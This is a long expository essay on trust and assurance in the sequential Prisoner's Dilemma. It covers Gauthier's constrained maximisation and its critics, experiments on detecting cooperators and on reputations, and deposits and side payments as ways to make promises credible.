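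Werner Güth and the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt model a trust game in which the first mover can pay for information about the second. If the 70/30 signal costs 0.1, first movers buy it only when the trustworthy share is between 16.7 and 37.5 per cent. Above 37.5 per cent they trust without buying the signal, so the population now settles at that share, with about 53 per cent of first movers buying it. If the price rises above 0.3, nobody buys the signal and being trustworthy is never profitable.

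Both models lead to a mixed population, because checking is worthwhile only while there are enough cheats to catch. Frank explains why an honest disposition might be visible. Güth and Kliemt assume that it is and ask who would make the effort to look. Their result is less reassuring for first movers, since each one who trusts blindly relies on others to limit the number of cheats, and the more effort checking takes, the fewer honest partners there are to meet.

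### When both players have to read each other

In Güth and Kliemt's game, only the first mover has to judge the other player. The philosopher David Gauthier considered the harder case of simultaneous play in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "straightforward maximisers" always do whatever is best for themselves. His "constrained maximisers" do their part in a fair joint plan, so long as they expect to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) emphasises that constrained maximisers must therefore estimate, before they cooperate, how likely the others are to do so.

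Gauthier first supposed that everyone's disposition was transparent, then replaced this with the more realistic assumption that people are "translucent". Others can judge a translucent person's disposition with less than certainty but with more than guesswork. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the calculation using three probabilities:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
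- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one who does recognise her, so that he exploits her.
- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

In the notation used here, the two dispositions earn, on average:

constrained: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S)

straightforward: P + rq(T − P)

Constrained maximisation pays when the first is larger than the second, or

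p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/[r(R − P)]

The first term on the right is the 4/3 that a trustworthy second mover needs. The second is what simultaneous play adds to that requirement, because a constrained maximiser can misjudge a partner and get 0, while a second mover who sees a defection can defect in return. This second term grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

Gauthier illustrates this with payoffs of 1 for exploiting someone, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The condition is then p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r. In an evenly divided population, the ratio must exceed 3. He supposed that constrained maximisers cooperate in two thirds of their encounters with each other and avoid exploitation in four fifths of those with the other kind. The ratio is then 10/3, which is just enough. If only a quarter of the population were constrained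 maximisers, the ratio would have to exceed 5, so the same abilities would fall well short.

With the 70/30 signal and a 20 per cent share of constrained maximisers, honest players do better than dishonest ones as second movers, by 3.1 to 2.2, but worse in simultaneous play. Suppose that in simultaneous play each player reads the other independently. Two constrained maximisers cooperate only if both get a good signal, so p is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. For q, a constrained maximiser has to misread a straightforward one who reads her correctly, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The ratio p/q is 7/3, but with the payoffs used here it has to exceed 8/3 for constraint to do better. Constrained maximisers therefore average about 1.13 and straightforward ones 1.17. Constrained maximisers would have to make up more than a quarter of the population to come out ahead.

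Each player in the simultaneous game therefore has to be good at judging others and easy to read herself. If a constrained maximiser judges others well but is hard to read, other constrained maximisers will take her for a cheat and defect. If everyone can see that she is decent but she can't judge others, she will cooperate with cheats and get 0. When the players move in turn, the first mover doesn't need to be easy to read, and the second doesn't need to be good at judging others.

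Detecting dispositions well isn't quite enough. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) argues that how well each player can do this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. She needs to know how good he is at recognising her before she can tell whether he will cooperate, and he needs to know the same about her.

The same article corrects an earlier version of Gauthier's argument, which held that constrained maximisers must expect more than straightforward ones because they have some chance of making a cooperative agreement and straightforward ones have none. That chance must also be large enough to outweigh the losses from exploitation. If a victim gets 0, the article argues, the probability of detecting a cheat times the value of cooperation must exceed the value of non-cooperation. With payoffs of 4 for cooperation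 and 1 for non-cooperation, that probability has to be above 1/4.

Gauthier's calculation also leaves out the case where one constrained maximiser mistakes another for a cheat and defects while the other cooperates. Franssen (1994) added this case in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. With the payoffs and independent readings used above, it does not move the dividing line. If each constrained maximiser simply cooperates after a good signal, their share still has to be above a quarter, because the one who defects by mistake gains part of what the other loses.

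Franssen's main objection, which is harder to repair, is that Gauthier's reasoning works for one person choosing a disposition on entering a population of rule-followers, who do not choose theirs. Two rational players facing each other would both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related difficulty with the rule "cooperate if the other would cooperate if I did". It is unclear how, if at all, a player following this rule would move against a copy of itself. The second mover avoids this difficulty because it responds to a move already made.

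Computer scientists have since used "translucent" in another sense. In Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2016), players believe that others may notice if they switch strategy. A player who decides to defect, for example, may fear that the partner will sense the guilt and defect too. If the partner would otherwise cooperate, and notices the switch with probability a, the expected payoff from defecting is 5(1 − a) + a, or 5 − 4a. That is no better than cooperating once a reaches 1/4. In sequential play, this fear deters a second mover only if the intention to defect shows before the first mover has acted.

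### How accurately people detect cooperators

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can detect each other's intentions. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The participants knew that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to appear friendly. After the conversation, each participant predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were more accurate than chance.

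Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, tried to repeat the result three times. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds of predicting cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds of predicting it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means no skill. The first study, with 60 participants in groups of three or four, found no sign of accuracy (0.90). The second followed the original study more closely and found some (2.19), as did the third (4.00), in which participants knew that their partners would learn their decisions.

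They then pooled their studies with the original and two others, by Jeannette Brosig and by Reed and colleagues, for about 700 participants in all. The combined ratio was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. People seem to have some ability to tell cooperators from defectors, but not much. The results varied a good deal between studies. Sparks and colleagues suspect that larger groups and shorter conversations give people less information to judge by, and the one study that found no such ability had the largest groups.

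The 70/30 signal in the earlier example has an odds ratio of 5.4, so it is more accurate than ordinary human judgement. A signal with h = 0.6 and f = 0.4 has a ratio of 2.25, close to the pooled figure. If 20 per cent of partners are trustworthy, a good signal raises the estimate to 27 per cent and a bad one lowers it to 14 per cent, which makes the signal barely worth using. When first movers use it, trustworthy second movers earn 2.8 and the others earn 2.6.

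Even that small advantage exists only if first movers are reasonably wary, and the participants tended to predict cooperation too often. If first movers trust 80 per cent of trustworthy partners and 64 per cent of the others, the odds ratio is again 2.25, about the level of accuracy found in these experiments, but h/f falls to 1.25, below the 4/3 needed to make honesty the better policy. Trustworthy second movers then earn 3.4, while cheats earn 3.56.

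These studies are an imperfect guide to second movers because they used simultaneous games, where people may defect out of fear as well as greed. An observer who correctly predicts a defection may have detected only fear, which a first mover would not need to worry about. The experiments don't show whether trustworthiness after a cooperative first move is easier or harder to detect.

Conversation seems to help more than looks alone. Other researchers have found that faces, expressions and voices carry some information about cooperation and honesty. But Sparks and colleagues point out that many of these studies used photographs or video clips of people who did not know a game was coming and so had little reason to disguise themselves. Predictions also seem less accurate when the judge sees only a recording or when the game is unexpected, perhaps because strangers who don't expect a game pay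 attention to other things about each other.

There is little evidence that people predict acquaintances better than strangers. When Sparks and colleagues reanalysed Brosig's data, they found that the few participants who already knew each other had predicted perfectly. But in their own first study, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance. Friends know more about each other, but that knowledge may also help them deceive each other.

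A player's announcement that they will defect is easy to interpret, because players have little reason to pretend to be cheats. Some participants made such announcements, and in every known case their partners believed them and were right. Sparks and colleagues excluded these cases because they would have made people look more perceptive than they are. A cheat might also promise to cooperate, so that promise helps a first mover only if cheats make it less often or less convincingly than cooperators do.

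### Past conduct as a signal

A record of what the partner did in earlier games avoids some of these problems, particularly if the partner did not expect anyone to see it. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that used such records with 264 students at Ohio State University. Each student kept one role, first or second mover, and played five games of ten rounds against different partners. The students learned only afterwards that they would play five more games with new partners, who might see their records. In seven sessions, both players saw each other's record. In the seven control sessions, only the second mover saw the other player's record.

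Cox and colleagues sorted second movers by their most common behaviour. "Defectors" defected the first time a partner cooperated. "Imitators" returned cooperation for a while and then stopped for good, as a selfish player might near the end of a game. "Cooperators" also returned cooperation at first, but did not follow that pattern.

The control sessions show how informative a second mover's record can be, because first movers there could not react to it. Of the 51 second movers who were not defectors in the later games, 36 had a clean record, meaning that they had not been defectors in the earlier games either. Only 4 of the 14 later defectors had a clean record. A clean record therefore had a hit rate of 71 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 29 per cent, almost the same as the signal in the worked example. Clean records were also more reliable than bad ones, since 15 of the 25 early defectors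 were not defectors later. The numbers are small, though, and imitators count as having clean records even though they eventually cheat.

First movers cooperated in 60.9 per cent of rounds when they could see second movers' records and in 53.4 per cent when they couldn't. The difference could be chance (a two-sided test gives p = 0.126), but cooperation did not collapse when selfish players were exposed. Standard theory predicts that it would, because a first mover who knows that the partner is selfish expects a defection in the last round and so has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

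First movers were more likely to open with cooperation when they saw from the records that a partner had been a cooperator or an imitator. When those who had been trusting in the earlier games faced a known defector, they opened with cooperation much less often than trusting first movers did in the control sessions. Those who had been wary, if anything, cooperated slightly more with known defectors, and for longer. Of the 26 wary first movers, 19 became trusting once they could see records, compared with 10 of 31 in the control sessions.

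This may be rational, because even a defector's record often included some cooperation, and a first mover who had expected none would raise their estimate of the partner's willingness to cooperate. Cox and colleagues similarly suggest that first movers start with different estimates of their partners, partly because people tend to expect others to behave as they would themselves, so the same record can make one first mover more trusting and another less.

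Cox and colleagues review four earlier experiments on one-shot games that also let players see their partners' histories. Three of them found more cooperation as a result. In all four, however, the players knew from the start that others would see what they did, so the extra cooperation may have come partly from first movers choosing better whom to trust and partly from players trying to build a good record.

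## Assurance: whether a rational second mover can keep its word

A second mover can try to win the first mover's trust by promising to cooperate, but it has a reason to break that promise once the first mover has cooperated. At that point, it gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. It had good reason to want the first mover's trust, because without it both players would have defected and it would have got 1. But after the first mover has cooperated, keeping the promise gains the second mover nothing more and lowers its payoff by 1.

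Both players could have worked this out when the second mover made its promise. If keeping the promise is irrational, a first mover who believes that its partner is rational has no reason to trust it, and both end up with a payoff of 1. The problem is hardest when the players will never meet again, nobody else will hear what happened and no court will enforce the promise.

### The Foole and Hobbes's reply

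Hobbes's Foole, who has said in his heart that there is no such thing as justice, raises this problem. He accepts that people make covenants and is willing to call breaking one unjust, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since everyone must look after his own preservation and contentment. He thinks the case for breaking one is strongest when the gain is so large that a man can disregard other people's power as well as their disapproval.

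Hobbes thinks there is no valid covenant to break where neither side has any security. For him, the question of whether it is rational to keep a covenant arises only if some power can compel performance or if "one of the parties has performed already", which is the second mover's position after a cooperative first move. He maintains that performing is in a person's interest in both cases.

Hobbes gives two reasons. First, an action that can be expected to lead to ruin does not become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. Second, nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks such breaches reasonable, and no group would knowingly accept or keep an ally who thought so. He might live safely among people who had misjudged him, but he could not count on their mistake. Hobbes says much the same about seizing a throne by rebellion.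 Even if the rebel succeeds, he could not reasonably have expected to, and others learn from his success to do the same.

This is a good answer to a second mover who is likely to be found out. Suppose that breaking a promise gains it 1 now, and that discovery would exclude it from one later exchange, leaving it with 1 instead of 4. Breaking the promise is then a mistake if the chance of discovery is above one third. Hobbes's outcast stands to lose his life, so a much smaller chance would deter him. But Hobbes has little to say to a second mover who can be confident of escaping discovery, except that nobody can be that confident.

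### Choosing a disposition and choosing an act

Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* gives even this second mover a reason to perform. He imagines people choosing, before they deal with anyone, whether to be straightforward maximisers or the more cooperative constrained maximisers. Mintoff sets out the simplest version of the argument, in which everyone can see everyone else's disposition. If a share p of other people are constrained maximisers, a constrained maximiser gets 4 from dealing with them and 1 from dealing with the rest, so on average she gets

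4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from everyone, because nobody who sees his disposition will cooperate with him. A constrained maximiser therefore does better whenever p is above zero. A second mover gets 4 if the first mover can see that it is trustworthy, and 1 if the first mover can see that it is not.

So far, Gauthier has argued only that it pays to be trustworthy. He then argues that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that come from it, so a constrained maximiser makes no mistake when she passes up the 5. Mintoff points out that a critic can deny that it is rational to acquire the disposition, or grant this and deny that it is rational to act on it.

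### What a sincere assurance requires

Perhaps nobody has ever chosen a disposition, so such a choice is an odd source of reasons for keeping a particular promise. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) tries to find the reason in the promise itself.

He retells Hume's story of the two farmers from the viewpoint of the one who needs help first. This farmer plans to sell up after the harvest and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. He is also a poor liar, so he will get help only if he sincerely assures his neighbour that he will return it. He would like to give that assurance, because getting help and returning it (4) is better for him than harvesting alone (1).

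According to Gauthier, the farmer can give a sincere assurance only if he intends to return the help and believes that he will. If he thinks of himself as rational and expects to have better reason not to help when the time comes, he can't believe that he will help. So he can't give a sincere assurance, and he harvests alone.

The farmer's best outcome would be to get help and leave for Florida without returning it (5). He might reach it by giving a sincere assurance and later changing his mind, but he can't plan to do both, because an intention to break the assurance would make it insincere. Among the courses of action he can choose as a whole, the best is to give the assurance and honour it. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has sufficient reason to return the help when the time comes.

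Gauthier then considers an objector who wants the farmer to be able to give the assurance but denies that honouring it would be rational. If the farmer has a reason to return the help but a stronger reason not to, he knows that he won't help, and his assurance is insincere. He also knows that he won't help if the reason to help is the stronger one today but he foresees that it will be the weaker one after the harvest.

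The objector finally suggests that it would be rational for the farmer to make himself irrational, by somehow convincing himself that he ought to return help. Gauthier finds no contradiction in this, but he thinks a theory of rationality is poor if people must trick themselves into being irrational to get what they want. He would rather judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for the person who uses it, including the assurances it makes possible. By that standard, it is rational for the farmer to deliberate in the way that leads him to return the help, since it gets him a payoff of 4 instead of 1.

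### Which assurances to honour

Even on this theory, honouring every assurance would be foolish. Gauthier imagines someone who promises to meet a friend tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He should break the promise if the friend would barely mind.

Honouring only those assurances that it was rational to give would be an incomplete remedy. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object that is worth that much to him, when he should have known that the seller would take $50. Because the offer was a mistake, the rule would let him keep his money once he had the object. A seller who knew that the buyer reasoned this way would not hand the object over, and the buyer would lose a purchase that he wanted to make even at $100.

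Gauthier's solution is to compare honouring the assurance with having given none at all. The promise to meet fails this test and the offer of $100 passes it. Macintosh (2022) states the principle negatively, saying that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never had it. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, the second mover gets 4 by honouring its assurance and would have got 1 without giving one, so it should cooperate even though breaking the assurance would get it 5.

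The test causes trouble when an assurance is a gamble. In another of Gauthier's examples, a person expects to get 5 if his partner does not help him. Mutual help will be worth 8 to him with a probability of 0.8 and nothing otherwise, or 6.4 on average, so it seems worth promising to return the help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0, when he would have had 5 without making it, so by the test he should break it. His partner gets 10 from mutual help, 0 from unreturned help and 9 from not helping. Foreseeing that the promise will be kept only with good luck, the partner expects just 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping, and declines. Both would have expected to gain from an assurance that held even in bad luck.

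Gauthier's solution is to let people adopt policies. Someone with a policy of honouring such gambles can ask whether the policy as a whole leaves him better off than having none. The policy can do so even when this particular promise has turned out badly.

Threats normally fail the test. Someone carries out a threat only after it has failed to deter, and by then he would have been better off never making it. Gauthier accepted that this argument undercut the defence of nuclear deterrence in his earlier papers, although he thought that policies might make some threats rational again. The argument does not apply to the second mover's warning that it will defect if the first mover does. Gauthier does not count this warning as a threat, because the second mover loses nothing by carrying it out.

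### The hitchhiker and the toxin

Two imaginary cases test whether Gauthier has found a real reason to keep one's word. Derek Parfit described the first in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and the only other driver in the area stops. The man has no money with him, but he promises a large reward once they reach his home. He knows that he never does anything that will be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay once he was home. Because he can't lie convincingly, the driver knows this too and leaves him in the desert.

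The second is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, which Gauthier discusses at length. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. But by eight o'clock you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know that tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

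Both cases rank the outcomes in the same way as the second mover's payoffs.

| | Trusted, and defects (5) | Trusted, and cooperates (4) | Not trusted (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harvest** | Gets help and gives none | Gets help and returns it | Harvests alone |
| **Hitchhiker** | Gets home and keeps the reward | Gets home and pays | Stays in the desert |
| **Toxin** | Gets the million and stays well | Gets the million and falls ill | Gets nothing |

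On Gauthier's theory, the hitchhiker should pay and you should drink the toxin. He points out that you would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to pour it down your throat at eight, if that were the only way to convince the scholar. Simply deciding to drink would be easier. This is a good argument for wanting to be the kind of person who drinks, but a weaker argument that someone who isn't strapped down, and already has the money in the bank, has a reason to drink.

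The philosopher Michael Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin puzzle. He thinks people are usually right to stick to their plans, because reopening every question would waste time and expose them to temptation. Someone who breaks a diet for a second dessert will probably regret it tomorrow. But a person who decides not to drink the toxin will never regret it, and at eight o'clock she can control only whether she gets ill. Similarly, a selfish second mover will not regret taking 5 instead of 4.

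Gauthier's best reply is that Bratman's clear-headed agent misses out on a million dollars that a slightly different reasoner would have received. She loses the money entirely because of how she deliberates, not through bad luck or a lack of information. Bratman can grant all this. It is unfortunate for her that the scholar rewards an intention she can't rationally form, but that doesn't change what drinking would do for her in the morning.

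Many people feel that the hitchhiker ought to pay because the driver saved his life and will lose out otherwise. In the toxin case, nobody loses anything if you don't drink, since the scholar was paying for an intention and you had it. Someone who would pay the driver but not drink the toxin is probably moved by fairness or gratitude, which Gauthier's argument does not rely on.

### Resolute choice

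Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice offers another way to keep one's word. Backward induction requires a person who expects to be tempted to treat her later choice as fixed and plan around it. McClennen's resolute chooser instead picks the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out because it is her plan.

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, denies that such a person acts against her preferences. She would rank the outcome worth 5 above the one worth 4 if she considered them apart from the plan, but she prefers to cooperate when she has to act and the plan has gone as she hoped. He thinks it a little misleading to call her a *constrained* maximiser, since she does what she most prefers. On his account, she follows the plan to advance her own interests and need not put the group's interest first.

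The choice between these theories matters mainly at a last move. McClennen notes that both kinds of maximiser may cooperate for a while in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but only the constrained one will cooperate in the final round. He also describes a game in which each player announces a choice and can revise it after hearing the other's, until both keep their choices. Even a selfish player cooperates in this game, because the other player can always respond to a defection. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, the first mover cannot respond if the second mover defects.

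McClennen acknowledges that psychologists have documented many preferences that change with context and look irrational, but he thinks some of these are useful and therefore rational. Parfit does not accept that being useful makes a preference rational.

### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees that being trustworthy can be in a person's interests and that it can be rational to make oneself trustworthy. He denies that this makes it rational to keep a promise when breaking it would be better for oneself.

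One of Parfit's cases comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does not help convince the robber, who already knows what the drug does. If every act that comes from an advantageous disposition is rational, then burning the manuscripts is rational too, and Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

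The case is a stronger objection to Gauthier's view in *Morals by Agreement* than to his later view. Parfit finished his paper in 1994 and did not take Gauthier's most recent work into account. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier counts an act as rational only if it comes from a good way of deliberating, and a man who burns what he wants to keep is hardly deliberating.

Another of Parfit's cases is harder for Gauthier to answer. Two people live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. The first tries to enslave the second by threatening to set off a bomb, and the second protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once held that it would be rational for the second to refuse and die. He later decided that nobody need stick to a disposition that has turned out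 to make his life worse. Parfit replies by supposing that ignoring threats saved the second man's life some time ago, and that rescuers have just landed, so he could hand over the coconut and soon be free. The disposition has done him more good than harm overall, even though it is about to kill him, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should refuse.

Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still beneficial. That would save the man on the island. But it would also release the second mover from its promise, because being trustworthy benefits the second mover only until the first mover has cooperated, and after that lowers its payoff by 1.

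The 1994 test for a single assurance avoids both results because it goes back no further than the moment of the assurance. The problem recurs with the policies that Gauthier introduced to deal with bad luck. If a person should honour a ruinous promise because his policy has served him well overall, it is difficult to see why the man on the island should hand over the coconut.

Parfit also questions why the usefulness of a theory of rationality should count in its favour. Gauthier argued early on that the standard theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent, itself recommends switching to his theory. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation gives us no reason to accept Gauthier's. Without appealing to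 the standard theory, Gauthier can still say that people who believe his theory do better. But a demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, and that belief would still be false.

Gauthier answers that a belief has to match a truth that doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but he sees no such standard for a single act. On his view, people can determine which acts are rational only by finding out which way of deliberating serves them best. More examples probably can't settle the disagreement, since it is about what "rational" applies to. Parfit seems to be right that a second mover who has already been trusted loses something by cooperating and gets nothing for it, but Gauthier is right that a player who always reasons from that fact will seldom be trusted.

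### Whether players can choose to be trustworthy

Other critics attack the earlier step, the choice of disposition. Mintoff describes a difficulty that several philosophers noticed, including Jordan Howard Sobel and Richmond Campbell. Two constrained maximisers who can see each other's dispositions perfectly may each wait for the other to decide, like two players who both follow the rule "imitate the other player". Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would remove the difficulty, but the definition is circular.

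Campbell's own solution uses the sequential game to define a constrained maximiser as someone who is ready to return cooperation when moving second, and who cooperates in other games with people she believes are ready to do the same. The definition is no longer circular, because returning a cooperative move after seeing it doesn't depend on guessing what the other player will do. But on this account, cooperation in simultaneous play requires people who can already resist the second mover's temptation to defect.

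Franssen objected that Gauthier's argument works for one rational newcomer among rule-followers but fails when both players choose their dispositions. Mintoff finds a similar inconsistency. Gauthier assumes that other people's behaviour responds to one's own when one chooses whether to cooperate, but that it is fixed when one chooses a disposition. Gauthier's text suggests the reply that choosing a disposition is only a way of presenting the argument, and that what matters is which disposition is best to have. Mintoff doubts that this is enough, because the best disposition also depends on how others respond.

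There is a better reply when the players take turns. Suppose the second mover can choose its disposition and the first mover can see it. A selfish first mover will cooperate only with a trustworthy partner, so the second mover gets 4 if it chooses to be trustworthy and 1 if it doesn't. The argument requires only that the first mover be rational and selfish.

The game theorist Ken Binmore would accept the arithmetic but deny that it describes a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player can commit itself in advance, and prove that it has, committing is a move and belongs in the description of the game. Cooperation in this larger game is not evidence of how a rational player would act in the original one. If the player can't commit, it remains free to choose when its turn comes and will take the 5. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* makes a similar objection, that Gauthier never specifies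 how a player would come to constrain its own future choices.

Gauthier's farmer, however, has no commitment device. He has decided not to defect, but he could still leave for Florida, because Gauthier holds that a rational person is able to do things she has no good reason to do. Insisting that a rational player must take the 5 whenever it can assumes the theory that Gauthier is challenging. Binmore also raises a more practical doubt about whether people can read one another well enough to recognise a sincere resolution. The evidence on how well people detect cooperators gives him some support.

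### What the first mover needs to know

This dispute involves three separate claims. The first is that it may be rational to become a trustworthy agent. The second is that it may be rational to act as one when the time comes. The third is that a trustworthy agent has different preferences from a selfish one, so its final choice involves no dilemma.

The puzzle disappears if the second mover has different preferences. Ben, who dislikes betrayal enough to value the 5 from defecting at only 3, returns cooperation because he wants to, and none of the available theories of rationality would tell him to do otherwise. Hobbes's just man is similar, since he scorns to owe his contentment to fraud. Binmore treats payoffs as a record of what a player would choose, so any second mover who knowingly returned cooperation would show that defecting was not worth more to it. This makes it true by definition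 that a second mover who values defecting more will defect, but it doesn't help a first mover, who can see the money at stake but not the second mover's preferences.

Asymmetric assurance requires less than most of these arguments try to establish. A first mover should cooperate if the chance of a cooperative reply is above 1/4, whether or not that reply would be rational. Imagine a hitchhiker who has trained himself to keep promises and will pay the driver even though he believes that paying is irrational. He is as safe a passenger as one who agrees with Gauthier. He can also promise sincerely, because he intends to pay and expects that he will. It is enough that he has become trustworthy and that the driver can tell. If he has not become trustworthy, it doesn't help the driver that becoming so would be rational.

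An agent can't take this route if it always does what it judges best at the moment of acting and can't alter its preferences or its judgement. It can keep its word only if keeping it is rational at that moment. If the standard theory of self-interest is correct, such an agent will defect despite its promise. If Gauthier is correct, it can promise sincerely and will cooperate. So a first mover who learns that its partner is perfectly rational still has to judge which theory of rationality the partner acts on, and it should cooperate if it puts the chance of Gauthier's above one in four.

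## Deposits, payments, repetition and small steps

The players don't need to settle the dispute about rationality if they can change the payoffs. The second mover gains 1 by answering cooperation with defection, so any arrangement that makes defecting worse by more than 1, relative to cooperating, makes an ordinary selfish player trustworthy. The second mover can put down a deposit that it loses if it defects, or the first mover can offer a reward for cooperating. They can also agree to deal with each other again, or divide the exchange into smaller parts.

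### Deposits

Suppose the second mover hands 1.5 to a third party before the first mover chooses. It loses the money if it defects after the first mover cooperates, and gets it back otherwise. In that case it gets 4 by cooperating and 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 by defecting, so it cooperates. Any deposit above T − R = 1 has this effect. Both players end up with 4, and the deposit costs the second mover only the use of the money until it is returned.

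The second mover must be able to answer defection with defection without losing its deposit. If it lost the 1.5 for any defection, it would cooperate even with a defector, because 0 is better than 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A selfish first mover would then defect and collect 5.

When selfish players move simultaneously, both need to put down a deposit. If only Ben does, Ann still does better by defecting, so Ben gains nothing from his deposit. The stricter terms work better here. If each player loses 1.5 for any defection, cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does. If each loses it only for defecting on a cooperator, the game becomes a stag hunt, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

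Someone also has to verify that the first mover cooperated and the second defected, and neither player is a reliable witness. If the first mover receives the lost deposit as compensation, it can gain 1.5 on top of its 4 by falsely reporting a defection. If nobody receives the deposit, the first mover has no reason to lie, but it also has no selfish reason to report a real defection. The players therefore need a third party who can see both moves, unless they are programs that can read each other's code.

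The deposit has to be larger if the referee makes mistakes. Suppose the referee catches 80 per cent of cheats but also wrongly penalises 10 per cent of honest second movers. Defecting then raises the chance of losing the deposit by 70 percentage points, so the deposit has to be above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. An honest second mover loses a tenth of the deposit on average. If the referee penalises honest players as often as cheats, no deposit is large enough.

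A betrayed first mover that receives the 1.5 as compensation is better off than if it had defected, so it can cooperate without predicting anything about its partner. If the deposit disappears instead, the first mover still has to trust the second mover to recognize that cooperating is in its own interest.

Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, tested deposits that disappear if the second mover keeps everything. The first mover had 2 and could keep it or invest it. An investment grew to 8, which the second mover could split evenly or keep. Keeping all 8 gained the second mover 4 more than splitting it, so only a deposit above 4 should have made a difference. Some second movers could choose a deposit above 4, while others could choose only smaller ones. In two other versions, the experimenters set the deposit.

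With the large deposit, first movers generally invested and second movers generally shared. Second movers who could choose the large deposit nearly always did. With a small deposit or none, sharing and investment both declined over the rounds, and investment in some cases fell to zero. The large deposit worked whether the second mover had chosen it or the experimenters had imposed it. This gives some support to Hobbes's solution, in which the sovereign in effect imposes a deposit on everyone.

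In early rounds, first movers invested more after a small deposit if it was the largest one available, apparently taking it as a sign of good faith. But second movers who made these deposits were no more likely to share than those who chose the same deposit when a larger one was available, and first movers eventually stopped treating the two groups differently.

Arranging a deposit also takes time and money. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) studied how agreements that fix compensation in advance evolve, and found that they support substantial cooperation when the cost of arranging them is within certain limits. In the payoffs used here, a second mover gains 3 from mutual cooperation, so it would pay up to 3 to set up a deposit that made the first mover trust it.

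### Payments for cooperation

The first mover can also offer the second mover a reward for returning cooperation. If the reward is 2, the second mover gets 4 + 2 = 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. The first mover keeps 4 − 2 = 2, which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The reward must be above T − R = 1 to persuade the second mover and below R − P = 3 to be worth offering. A selfish first mover would offer slightly more than 1.

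The first mover pays the reward every time the exchange succeeds, while the second mover loses a deposit only if it cheats. With the smallest adequate reward, the first mover gets almost 3 and the second slightly more than 5. With a deposit, each gets 4, so first movers should prefer deposits and second movers should prefer rewards.

A reward can also reverse the assurance problem, so that the second mover must trust the first mover to pay. Once the second mover has cooperated, a selfish first mover would rather keep the money, so the offer works only if the first mover has already given up control of the money. The offer should also lapse if the first mover defects. Otherwise a second mover would cooperate even with a defector to earn the reward of 2, and the first mover would get more by defecting (5 − 2 = 3) than by cooperating (2).

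In simultaneous play, each player has to reward the other. *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested a scheme in which each player announces a binding payment for the other's cooperation before they play. With the payoffs used here, if both offered 2, the payments would cancel out when both cooperated, leaving each player with 4. A player who defected on a cooperator would get 5 − 2 = 3. Against a defector, a player would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating would therefore be better whatever the other player did.

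Andreoni and Varian's subjects played 15 rounds of a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma without offers and then 25 rounds with them. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, report that cooperation in this experiment rose from 26 to 50 per cent. According to Bracht and Feltovich, people cooperated only about 70 per cent of the time even after offers large enough in theory. Part of the shortfall may come from offers that only just matched the gain from defecting. One player needed an offer of 3 and the other needed 4, and at exactly those amounts each earned the same whether or not they cooperated. Andreoni and Varian found the results encouraging, but saw signs that people's tastes for cooperation and equity also mattered.

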